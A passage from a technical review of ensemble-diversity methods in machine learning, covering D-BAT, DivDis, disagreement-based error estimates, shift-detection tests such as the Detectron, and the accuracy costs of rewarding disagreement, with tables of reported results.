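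The one exception is images that contain more than two useful features. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the four-part images that Teney's group had introduced. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy from 66.5% to 75.1% for the house numbers and from 62.5% to 66.1% for the clothing, but only from 51.5% to 53.4% for the photographs. Extra members can help when there are more features to find, provided the network can learn them.

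### Swapping the best architecture

The spurious ratio depends on the network as well as the data, because different networks tend to learn different shortcuts. Benoit and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 task to demonstrate this. They compared ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network whose design does not encode which pixels are neighbours. For each network, they found an artificial rule for dividing the images that it learned more readily than the other network did. In the training set, both rules always agreed with the true labels.

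They then made two unlabelled sets. In the first, the MLP's preferred rule was always wrong and ResNet18's was right half the time. In the second, the two were reversed. The table shows D-BAT's accuracy.

| Unlabelled set | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's rule always wrong, ResNet18's right half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's rule always wrong, MLP's right half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

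The training data never changed, so the unlabelled set alone reversed the networks' order. The first D-BAT member learns whichever rule its architecture prefers. Contradicting that rule gives the right answer for every unlabelled image if the rule is always wrong on them, but for only half of them if the rule is right half the time. When the researchers moved gradually from one unlabelled set to the other, accuracy rose steadily for one network and fell for the other. A transformer and ResNet18 also swapped places, though the contrast was smaller. The transformer reached 76.4% against ResNet18's 58.1% with one set, and 68.1% against 79.0% with the other.

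The high scores should be interpreted cautiously because the test images came from the same source as the unlabelled ones. With two classes, reversing a rule that is always wrong gives the right answer every time. A second member could therefore score well just by contradicting the first on images from that source, without learning what distinguishes the two groups of classes.

### Disagreeing by recognising the data set

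That loophole also exists outside artificial tasks. Suppose the training pictures of cows and camels came from one camera and the unlabelled pictures from another that adds a slight blue tint. A second member could apply the landscape rule to pictures without the tint and reverse it on pictures with the tint. It would fit every training example and disagree with the first member on every unlabelled picture without using any features of the animals.

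The spurious ratio affects whether labelling some of the unlabelled pictures would reveal this member's flaw. If the landscape rule is wrong on all of those pictures, this member is right on all of them and would look perfect when checked against their labels. It would still misclassify cows on grass photographed by the new camera. At a ratio of 0.5, it is right half the time, so a few labels would reveal the flaw.

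Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this limit of D-BAT, and DivDis can fail in a similar way. Suppose one head reverses the landscape rule only on the brighter half of the tinted pictures. Its predictions would be roughly independent of the landscape rule, but brightness is as irrelevant to the animals as the tint is.

Heads can more easily disagree by just detecting which images are unlabelled when those images are artificial, because a single alteration often marks all of them. The method in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* rewards heads for moving away from their average prediction on blurred copies of the training images. A head can do this by detecting the blur and changing its answer. That may be enough to flag images that resemble the blurred ones, but it doesn't require the heads to learn a different feature of the scene.

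A more accurate disagreement penalty would not remove the problem. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that losses other researchers have used to maximise disagreement are inconsistent, meaning that a model can minimise the loss perfectly and still not disagree as much as possible. The paper includes D-BAT among the methods with this kind of objective and proposes a replacement loss as a sounder basis for them. The new loss could increase disagreement and tighten estimates of the worst possible error. But the member that reacts to the blue tint already disagrees on every unlabelled picture, so even an ideal loss would not penalise it.

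### How far can inductive bias be trusted?

Defenders reply that networks do not choose at random among the rules that fit. Pagliardini and colleagues say D-BAT looks among the few simplest rules, not just the simplest. If the right rule is the second or third simplest, two or three members may be enough, and the strange ensembles of Proposition 2 are irrelevant because no network would learn them. Lee and colleagues likewise credit DivDis with the "automatic discovery of meaningful complementary features".

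An experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this view. Each of three inputs predicted the label, and independently trained networks used a roughly equal mix of all three, while DivDis heads relied more on separate inputs. The mutual information term doesn't refer to individual inputs, so the network's inductive biases must have helped to separate them. DivDis also found the true rule in the square task when the researchers added noise that made that rule harder to learn than the spurious one. However, both tasks had only two or three inputs, so the heads had few other features to use. The agreement scores from Benoit's group show that ensemble members also learned orderly rules on real images, but that an orderly rule can have a worst-group accuracy of 25%.

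How well a network's preference for simple rules suits a task has to be tested, and recent work suggests that it suits image tasks well. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to redesign the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. On image tasks, the best functions it found were almost identical to the standard ones, so the usual preference for simple rules was already close to ideal. On several other tasks, functions that favoured more complex rules did better. Searching among the simplest rules is therefore a reasonable way to find the right one for photographs, but less so for tasks where the right rule is complex.

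The preference also seems to come largely from the network's design. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites work on untrained networks in which the architecture alone explains the simplicity bias. This fits the result that changing the architecture changed which rule D-BAT found. It also supports Benoit and colleagues' proposal to give each member a different architecture or pretraining, since members with the same design share its biases however strongly the loss pushes them to disagree.

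Another option is to make ensemble members differ in something other than their answers. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) keeps several versions of a model while adapting it to unlabelled test images. It compares strategies for keeping the versions different, and one based on gradients gave the best accuracy on tests that included coloured digits, Waterbirds and drawings of ImageNet classes. That ranking does not establish whether any version had learned the right feature, and Waterbirds and coloured digits are among the easier tests.

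*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) explains why coloured digits, Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs are easier cases. Their spurious signal is simple and changes sharply between training and test, which roughly meets one of the paper's conditions for removing it. Those conditions can weaken when many subtle features change at once. Office-Home is closer to this harder case because its product pictures and ordinary photographs differ in lighting, background and viewpoint together, and D-BAT's gains there were small. Most of the large successes of forced disagreement come from data with one obvious shortcut and one clear alternative, which leaves few wrong rules for a second member to learn.

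## How well does disagreement predict error on new data?

An ensemble member that has learned an irrelevant rule can still help reveal errors, because when two classifiers give the same picture different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Engineers hope to use such disagreement to tell whether an input is unfamiliar, whether a particular answer is wrong, and how often a classifier errs on new data. A method can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the others.

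The rate at which two classifiers disagree logically implies a lower limit on their average error. If they disagree on 30% of a set of pictures, at least one of them is wrong on each of those pictures, so their error rates add up to at least 30% and average at least 15%. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) note in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that two networks that each have an error rate of ε can disagree on anything from none of the inputs to a fraction 2ε of them.

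With two classes, exactly one classifier is wrong whenever they disagree, so the relation is exact:

average error = ½ × disagreement rate + share of inputs on which both are wrong.

The last term is the shared error, which cancels out of the variance and can't be detected by comparing outputs. Agreement therefore sets no upper limit on error. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures, which guarantees an average error of at least 25.5%, but the actual average was 74.1%. The lower limit also applies only to the average, so one of two classifiers that disagree could still be right every time.

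### Ordinary networks disagree about as often as they err

The disagreement rate of two networks is often close to their error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal reported this in 2020 for pairs of models trained on separate data sets. Jiang and colleagues found that the two rates are close even when the networks are trained on the same data, like the members of a deep ensemble. The table shows their results for image classifiers trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on new photographs from the same source.

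| What differed between the two networks | Average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Further comparisons covered three image data sets and networks with different widths, depths and training batch sizes. For pairs that shared their training data, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. The ratio can fall outside this range. On ImageNet, the copies of ResNet-50 had an error of 24.1% and disagreed on 16.0% of the pictures, a ratio of 1.5.

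Jiang's group attributes the match between disagreement and error to calibration. An ensemble is calibrated if, among all the pictures that a given share of its networks label "cow", the same share really are cows. For example, some pictures might be labeled "cow" by 80% of the networks and "camel" by 20%. Two networks picked at random disagree on such a picture with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these pictures show cows, and a random network errs on those with a probability of 0.2. The other 20% show camels, and it errs on those with a probability of 0.8. Its total error rate on these pictures is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 0.32. The same calculation works for every split of the votes, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate over the whole data set.

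If only 60% of those pictures showed cows, the networks would still disagree at a rate of 0.32, but their error rate would be 0.44. In general, the two rates differ by at most the ensemble's calibration error, calculated over all classes, not just the most popular one. This limit was loose in the experiments. Networks that differed only in their starting weights had a gap of 0.030 between the two rates and a calibration error of 0.098.

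The equality applies to whole data sets, not single pictures. Nakkiran and Bansal had found many inputs on which disagreement exceeds error and many on which it falls short, and these differences largely cancel out. An engineer could therefore use the disagreement rate to estimate how often a network is wrong, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

In these tests, the new data came from the same source as the training data. Jiang and colleagues also tried PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement approximately equaled error in all but three combinations: training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs. Two of the three pair photographs with sketches,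 probably the largest difference in style in the collection.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the calibration argument is circular. To know that an ensemble is calibrated on new data, engineers need labels for that data, and with those labels they could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that engineers can perhaps assume calibration on data from the same source as the training data.

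To test how far calibration can be relied on, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included pictures on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Calibration therefore fails where a warning would be most useful. The error rate still rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, and the gap between the two nearly stopped growing. Disagreement thus predicted error on the new photographs, but the calibration theorem does not explain why.

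They also show that the expected disagreement rate equals the error rate that the ensemble's own probabilities imply. In the example above, the figure of 0.32 came from the votes alone. The disagreement rate therefore includes aleatoric uncertainty. For example, two networks may disagree about a blurred picture when no amount of extra training data would settle what it shows.

### Agreement on the line

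*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a pattern that does not require disagreement to equal error. It builds on work by Miller and colleagues, who plotted many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data, with one point per model. For many pairs of data sets, the points lie almost exactly on a straight line once both accuracies are converted to a probit scale. This scale replaces each percentage with the value below which that percentage of a standard normal distribution falls, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Fitting the line requires labels for the new data.

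Baek's group plotted agreement instead, which requires no labels. For each pair of networks, they measured how often the two gave the same answer on familiar data and on new data. Whenever the accuracies lay on a line, the agreements did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and height. An engineer can therefore estimate accuracy on new data as follows:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled familiar data.
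2. Measure the agreement of every pair of networks on familiar data and on the new, unlabelled data.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line through them.
4. Use that line to turn each network's familiar accuracy into a predicted accuracy on the new data.

On CIFAR-10.1, a later recreation of the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on familiar data (a probit value of 1.645), the line predicts a probit value of 1.205, or 88.6% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies predicts 87.9%.

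A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new data. The table gives its average error in percentage points. R² measures how well a line fits the agreements, with 1 for a perfect fit. "Plain agreement" uses the agreement rate itself as the accuracy estimate. "Confidence threshold" sets a confidence level so that the share of familiar inputs below it equals the error rate on those inputs, then counts the new inputs below it.

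| New data | R² | Agreement line | Plain agreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 5.98 | 1.21 |
| New ImageNet test set | 0.993 | 2.06 | 6.70 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.974 | 1.32 | 2.57 | 1.31 |
| Satellite pictures | 0.995 | 1.30 | 8.99 | 1.53 |
| Camelyon17 tumours | 0.226 | 5.47 | 6.79 | 11.93 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 7.35 | 12.12 |

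Predictions from the agreement line had about half the error of those from plain agreement on the snow pictures, and less than half on the other three data sets where the line fitted well. Assuming that disagreement equals error is therefore much less useful once the data change. The line fitted poorly on tumour images from a new hospital and on pictures from wildlife cameras, where networks with similar accuracy on familiar data varied widely in accuracy on the new data. Its predictions for these two data sets were off by about five points. An engineer can anticipate these errors because the line's poor fit is visible without labels.

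Models that are not neural networks, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, are another exception. Their agreement may also fall on a line, but not on the same line as accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, another recreation of CIFAR-10, the slopes of the two lines differed by more than chance would explain, even for neural networks. The method also needs a collection of networks, although snapshots from a single training run can serve as one. With such snapshots, the method's estimates were off by an average of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on the new ImageNet test set.

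This method does not assume calibration, but it does assume that the two lines match. If every network in the collection classified cows and camels by the landscape, and the new pictures all showed cows on sand and camels on grass, the networks would agree almost perfectly on old and new pictures alike. The line would fit well, but it would predict high accuracy on the new pictures, where the networks would nearly always be wrong. The networks evidently did not all make the same mistakes on the data sets in the table.

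### What changes when the disagreement is deliberate

Jiang's and Baek's groups studied networks that were not trained to disagree. When networks are trained to disagree, the training objective can fix the disagreement rate in advance, and the rate then provides little information about the labels.

If D-BAT makes two members contradict each other on every input in a two-class unlabelled set, exactly one is right each time, so their average error is 50% whatever the true labels are. Either member could be perfect or always wrong. If DivDis makes two heads independent and each head splits its answers evenly between the two classes, they disagree on 50% of the inputs, and their average error could be anything from 25% to 75%.

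The calibration theorem doesn't help either. Forcing members to disagree changes their votes without changing the correct answers, so a calibrated ensemble will generally stop being calibrated. The agreement line also fails if the members train to disagree only on the new data, because that lowers their agreement there but not on the familiar data.

Deliberate disagreement can still be informative if we measure how easily it arises. If a model cannot disagree with a classifier on new inputs without also disagreeing with it on familiar ones, the training data probably determine the answers to the new inputs too. Two of the methods below directly measure how easily disagreement arises, one to bound the overall error and the other to detect a change in the data.

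### Limiting the error with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from an identity. A classifier's error is its disagreement with the truth, so

error on new data = error on familiar data + (disagreement with the truth on new data − disagreement with the truth on familiar data).

The truth about the new data is unknown. They therefore train a second model, the critic, to agree with the classifier on familiar data and disagree with it on new data, and put the critic in place of the truth. With n familiar examples and m new ones, the bound is

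error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + (critic's disagreement on new data − critic's disagreement on familiar data) + √[ (n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm) ].

The last term allows for chance variation in the samples, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of familiar inputs, and the critic contradicts it on 2% of familiar inputs and 32% of new ones. The other terms give 10 + (32 − 2) = 40%. With 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term adds 3.4 percentage points. With only 68 new examples, as in the study's smallest test sets, it would add about 19.

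The bound assumes that replacing the true labels with the critic's does not make the difference in brackets smaller. The argument for this is that the critic was trained to contradict this particular classifier, whereas the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. But the critic is deliberately weak. It is a linear layer that uses only the classifier's internal features or its final outputs, and the true rule may depend on something such a layer cannot express. A more powerful critic would not help because, like a D-BAT member, it could contradict every answer on the new data just by distinguishing that data from the training data.

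Apart from sampling error, the assumption holds exactly when the bound does, so confirming it in a given case requires labels. Rosenfeld and Garg checked it on 11 image benchmarks with several training methods. The table shows the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, and how often the predicted accuracy was no higher than the true accuracy.

| Method | Average gap | Did not overstate accuracy |
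|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic on outputs | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| Critic on outputs, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 75.6% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 points | 30.0% |

With δ = 0.01, the bound allows a failure rate of about 1%. The confidence threshold came closer on average but was too optimistic in 70% of cases, and its errors grew as the true accuracy fell. An engineer might well prefer the bound, though it is looser, when deciding whether a classifier is safe to deploy, but might not when ranking several classifiers.

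The table leaves out domain-adversarial training, a family of methods that makes the features of familiar and new data hard to tell apart. For classifiers trained this way, the bound from a critic on the outputs held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this problem. If a critic disagrees with the classifier 30 points more often on new data than on familiar data, then checking whether the two agree on an input can tell new from familiar with 65% accuracy. Training that keeps the accuracy of such checks close to 50% also keeps the critic from disagreeing much more on new data, whether or not the classifier is right.

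A classifier that has learned only the landscape could fail in the same way without any such training. If its features contain nothing about the animal, the critic cannot distinguish a cow on sand from a camel on sand. The critic must agree with the classifier about camels on sand in the training data, so it will also label the cow a camel. The error bound will then be low even if every new picture shows a cow on sand.

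Two papers from 2025 revise the method in opposite directions. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, find the critic too pessimistic. Where familiar and new data overlap, it is trained to both agree and disagree with the classifier on the same kinds of input, and it ends up disagreeing more than necessary. They train another model to tell the two data sets apart and use it to reduce the reward for disagreement on new inputs that look familiar. In their tests without domain-adversarial training, the average gap for critics on outputs fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of valid bounds also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%. The resulting failure rate was 6.6%, while the chosen δ allowed 1%. Mishra and Liu suspect that their method sometimes overestimates the overlap.

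The other paper, *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, deals with the critic disagreeing too little. With more than two classes, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss can leave it agreeing where disagreement would increase the difference in brackets. With ten classes, this can happen for kinds of input that are up to 1.8 times as common in the new data as in the familiar data. A bound from such a critic looks tighter than it should. The paper's replacement loss produced the larger difference in almost 80% of 130 combinations of data and classifier.

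The replacement made the bounds more reliable for most values of δ. But for small values, bounds from both losses failed more often than δ allowed, whereas Rosenfeld and Garg had found failure rates at or below that limit. Part of the difference may be that the newer experiments included some domain-adversarial classifiers, which Rosenfeld and Garg had excluded from their check.

The two criticisms are compatible. On inputs that overlap with the training data, and whose correct labels have not changed, the classifier should be about as accurate as before, so a critic's disagreement there is uninformative. Outside the overlap, a critic that doesn't disagree as much as possible can make the bound lower than the true error. In practice, it is hard to tell without labels where the overlap ends.

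### Testing whether a batch of data has changed

A hospital may only want to know whether its new patients differ from the old ones in a way that could mislead a classifier. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) propose a test for this, called the Detectron, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. It works in five steps:

1. Train a new model to give the correct labels on the training data and to contradict the deployed classifier on a small batch of new inputs.
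2. Remove the inputs on which it succeeds, and train another model to contradict the classifier on the rest. Repeat this until up to five models have been trained.
3. Record the share of the batch on which at least one model contradicts the classifier.
4. Do the same for 100 batches of the same size from the familiar source, using examples kept out of training.
5. Raise an alarm if the share for the new batch is higher than for 95% of the familiar ones.

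The training data take priority because, in a batch of 10 inputs, each disagreement has a weight of 1/11, so all ten together weigh less than one training example. Some of the disagreement will still be arbitrary, but the same arbitrary disagreement occurs on the familiar batches, so only disagreement above that level counts.

A variant of the test replaces the share in step 3 with the entropy of the models' averaged predictions. The next table shows how often each test detected a real change from batches of 10 and 50 inputs, with false alarms held at 5%. The changes were from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, from one group of hospitals to another in Camelyon17, and between health systems in a set of heart disease records.

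| Test | CIFAR-10.1: 10 | 50 | Camelyon17: 10 | 50 | Heart disease: 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23% | 74% | 10% | 13% | 2% | 32% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% | 13% | 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |

On Camelyon17, the Detectron almost always detected the change in the data from ten unlabelled images, while an ordinary ensemble rarely did. The best of the other methods in the study detected it 42% of the time with ten images. The Detectron's advantage was small with ten CIFAR-10.1 photographs, which differ only subtly from the originals. On the heart disease data, the Detectron used decision trees and the ordinary ensembles used small neural networks, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of induced disagreement.

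The original loss has a stronger form of the flaw in Rosenfeld and Garg's. It rewards the new model for spreading its probability evenly over all the other labels. Suppose there are ten classes, and a kind of input is five times as common in the new data as in the familiar data. If both data sets count equally, the loss is lowest when the new model gives the classifier's label a probability of about 17% and each of the other nine about 9%. The classifier's label is still the most probable, so the new model agrees with the classifier. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* tested its replacement loss on the heart disease records with five levels of severity instead of two. The AUROC for telling changed batches from unchanged ones rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with ten inputs, and from 0.913 to 0.984 with twenty.

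Ginsberg and colleagues' test does not measure harm, although they call the changes they look for harmful. Their theorem shows only that a high enough rate of disagreement on new inputs implies that the inputs have changed. All three changes in the table lowered the classifier's accuracy, so these results do not show how often the test would react to a harmless one. The researchers warn that a sensitive test could keep a useful classifier from groups of people missing from its training data.

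An experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 gives some evidence about individual answers. It trained up to ten models in sequence and measured the classifier's accuracy on the inputs that no model had yet contradicted. This accuracy rose as models were added, so the inputs on which the models disagreed early were more likely to be ones the classifier had got wrong. However, the order of the disagreements matters, and training must stop in time. If it continues for too long, the models learn to contradict the classifier on every input from both datasets, and their disagreement stops being informative.

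### Confining disagreement to new classes

*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) relies mainly on the timing of training to detect inputs from classes absent from the training data, such as X-rays of a new disease. The method assumes a batch of unlabelled inputs that mixes known and new classes, which a hospital could collect each week.

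The members all start from the same trained classifier. For each member, the researchers label the entire unlabelled batch with a different known class, then continue training on the labelled data and the batch together. Suppose the three members' labels are "cat", "dog" and "truck", and the batch includes ships, which are a known class, and submarines, which are new. If training went on long enough, each member would learn to give its own label to every picture in the batch, so the members would disagree about the ships as well as the submarines.

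Early stopping prevents this. The labelled data contain many correctly labelled ships, so a ship labelled "cat" is an outlier among similar pictures, and networks usually learn such mislabelled examples late. The members learn a submarine's arbitrary label sooner because no labelled submarines conflict with it. Țifrea and colleagues stop training each member when its accuracy on held-out labelled pictures is highest. At that point the members should all still classify a ship as "ship" but disagree on whether a submarine is a "cat", "dog" or "truck". They prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network, provided the inputs form well-separated clusters of similar size.

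In the main tests, half of a data set's classes were known and half were new, and half of the unlabelled batch came from the new classes. The table gives the AUROC for recognising new classes among pictures outside the batch. The second method is a single classifier trained to distinguish the labelled data from the batch, also with early stopping.

| Data set | Ordinary ensemble of five | Telling the two sets apart | Arbitrary labels, three members |
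|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

On a collection of medical images with unseen diseases, the average AUROC rose from 0.85 for the best earlier method to 0.91. The comparison with the second column shows that the members do more than recognise which set a picture came from. Catching 95% of the pictures from new classes in CIFAR-10 would still mean false alarms on 43% of the familiar pictures, compared with 61% for an ordinary ensemble.

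The method needs at least a few examples of each new class in the batch. It also requires retraining the members for every batch, so it does not suit decisions that cannot wait. The disagreement does not indicate the right answer either, because the labels that produce it are arbitrary. If the original classifier mistakes a familiar ship for a truck, the members inherit that mistake and may all repeat it. A cow on sand could go undetected in the same way if the network treats it like the many labelled camels on sand, because early stopping will then preserve the answer "camel" in every member.

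## What does added disagreement cost, and does model size matter?

Early stopping and separate unlabelled sets help keep members in agreement on familiar inputs. Many other methods reward disagreement on the training examples, most of which a large network already classifies correctly. Abe and colleagues measured how this affects an ensemble's predictions. They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, usually with four members, and added to the loss one of four measures of how far apart the members' probabilities are. They varied the sign and strength of this term to reward or penalise diversity.

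The table shows how many ensembles did better or worse than an ordinary ensemble by more than two standard errors. The small networks were ResNet 8 and LeNet, and the large ones were ResNet 18 and other modern designs.

| Training term | Networks | Better | No clear change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards diversity | Small | 66 of 85 | 7 of 85 | 12 of 85 |
| Rewards diversity | Large | 14 of 134 | 38 of 134 | 82 of 134 |
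| Penalises diversity | Small | 3 of 82 | 33 of 82 | 46 of 82 |
| Penalises diversity | Large | 37 of 155 | 78 of 155 | 40 of 155 |

Rewarding diversity helped most of the small networks and hurt most of the large ones. For small networks, a reward for variance helped in all 20 tests, while one that compares each member with the average of the others helped in 10 of 23 and hurt in 11. All four types of reward hurt large networks more often than they helped. On ImageNet, the accuracy of three ResNet 18 networks fell from 71.5% to 71.1% with a moderate reward and to 70.2% with a strong one.

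The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.1, the recreated test set, so the benefits of added diversity did not outweigh its drawbacks on slightly unfamiliar pictures either. However, these tests measured prediction quality, not how well disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs.

Between the two extremes, a little added diversity can improve performance, but too much can reduce it. Abe's group trained simple networks on tables of forest data. Rewarding diversity during training improved networks with two layers of 32 units but made networks with eight layers of 1,024 units worse at every strength. For networks with eight layers of 512 units, a mild reward seemed to help, but a stronger one did harm. *NeuroTrails* (2025), which trains several sparse heads on a shared network, likewise reports that disagreement above a certain level lowers performance. In one of its ensembles, the share of test inputs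 on which the heads disagreed fell from 30–40% early in training to 14.6% at the end, while accuracy rose.

### Why confident networks lose

Suppose two members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99. The ensemble's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the average probability, is 0.01. If training lowers one member's probability to 0.79, the average falls to 0.89 and the loss rises to about 0.12.

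Abe and colleagues define diversity as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. In this example, the members' average loss rises by 0.113, while diversity rises by only 0.006. The other member cannot compensate, because even a probability of 1 would bring the average probability only to 0.895.

Undecided members can differ more without changing the ensemble's loss. If two members each give the correct class a probability of 0.5 and then move to 0.3 and 0.7, their average is still 0.5, so the loss stays the same.

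Large networks make confident, correct predictions on many inputs. Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble of ResNet 50 networks had a confidence of at least 0.9 on about 55% of ImageNet's validation images, and about 95% of those predictions were correct. Rewarding diversity would be harmless if it affected only the wrong predictions, but that would require identifying them in advance.

The researchers looked at the test pictures on which the diversity-trained members disagreed most and found that an ordinary ensemble had classified most of them correctly. Much of the added disagreement would therefore have been a false alarm.

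If this explanation is right, the harm should shrink when members can err in opposite directions. Squared error allows this, because an output can be too high as well as too low. When Abe's group trained large networks on the CIFAR labels with squared error, rewarding diversity improved 12 of the 16 ensembles. Label smoothing, which trains networks to give less confident answers, reduced the harm but did not remove it.

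Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found similar drawbacks in an experiment on language models. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, they copied a partly trained model and continued training both, rewarding the copy for differing from the original on the training text. The table shows the results for a model with 2.8 million parameters, in bits per byte of text. The ensemble averages its members' log probabilities.

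| Pair of models | Average member loss | Diversity | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late copy, no reward | 1.542 | 0.007 | 1.535 |
| Late copy, diversity rewarded | 1.554 | 0.020 | 1.534 |
| Trained separately from the start | 1.542 | 0.030 | 1.512 |

The reward almost tripled diversity but hardly changed the ensemble's loss. Across four sizes of up to 51 million parameters, higher member losses offset between 93% and 106% of the added diversity. With a plain average of the probabilities, the ensemble got worse at all four sizes. Training the two models separately increased diversity more than the reward did, without making the members worse.

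### Diversity that cancels out

Squared error also permits diversity that has no value. Suppose two members both correctly predict 3. If one adds 10 to all its predictions and the other subtracts 10, they predict 13 and −7. Their average is still 3, but the variance has risen from 0 to 100.

Separate training would prevent this, because each member's squared error has also risen to 100. But engineers sometimes train all the members together on the ensemble's loss, which equals the average member loss minus the diversity. More generally, training can minimise

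average member loss − β × diversity,

where β = 0 means separate training and β = 1 means joint training. If two members shift by δ in opposite directions, this loss changes by (1 − β)δ². The shift is costly when β is below 1 and free when β is 1. Above 1, training can lower the loss without limit by pushing the members ever further apart.

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, prove that the same limit on β applies to a wide range of losses, including those for classifiers. They also found that, in practice, joint training shifted members' predictions by constant offsets that cancelled out across the ensemble. On four regression data sets, diversity rose sharply as β approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error. Subtracting each member's offset typically removed about half of the diversity under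 joint training and left the ensemble's predictions unchanged. Removing random members harmed jointly trained ensembles much more than separately trained ones, because the remaining offsets no longer cancelled.

Joint training also made classifiers less accurate. When Jeffares and colleagues used it on ImageNet, accuracy fell for all eight network designs they tested, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. With five ResNet 18 networks, it fell from 68.1% to 62.7%. The strongest reward that Abe and colleagues used on ImageNet, which corresponds to β = 0.9, lowered ResNet 18's accuracy by only 1.3 points. The two studies trained their networks differently, but the comparison fits the finding that most of the damage occurs close to β = 1.

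A constant offset adds the same variance at every input, so it cannot help distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. An engineer who checked only that the total spread had grown would mistake it for a success.

### What confined disagreement costs

All four terms that Abe and colleagues tested act on the training data, and their study leaves out methods that make members differ in their weights, internal features or gradients. It therefore does not settle how much disagreement hurts performance when training encourages it only on unfamiliar inputs. In their review of earlier work, they found consistent gains only for small networks or for methods that used additional data.

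The next table compares their result with the reported accuracy of three other methods on familiar images. The second row shows the version of Rubinstein and colleagues' method that best detected new classes.

| Method | Inputs on which members must differ | Familiar images | Ordinary ensemble | With added disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong diversity reward | All training images | ImageNet | 71.5% | 70.2% |
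| Hard-example penalty | Mainly hard training images | ImageNet | 85.5% | 82.9% |
| D-BAT | Photographs of other classes | Five CIFAR-10 classes | 92% | 91.2% |
| Repulsive last layers | TinyImageNet photographs | CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 80.5% |

The two methods that used separate images lost less than a point. Their networks and data differ from those in the first two rows, and in the last row only the output layers could change, so the table is weak evidence that confining disagreement to separate images caused the smaller loss. It does suggest that the loss can be small.

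The strength of the disagreement term matters at least as much. Rubinstein and colleagues' penalty barely reduced accuracy when they tuned it for prediction, but eliminated nearly all of it when they tuned it to detect corrupted pictures. Jain and colleagues report no loss of accuracy on data like the training data, but their rule for setting the strength is meant to prevent such a loss.

Confining disagreement to blurred images, as in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, also shifts some of the loss in accuracy to those images. A slightly blurred cow is still recognisable as a cow, but heads trained to disagree on blurred images are less likely to classify it correctly. That is acceptable if a person will look at every blurred image, but not if the ensemble has to label them itself.

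### Stronger members agree more

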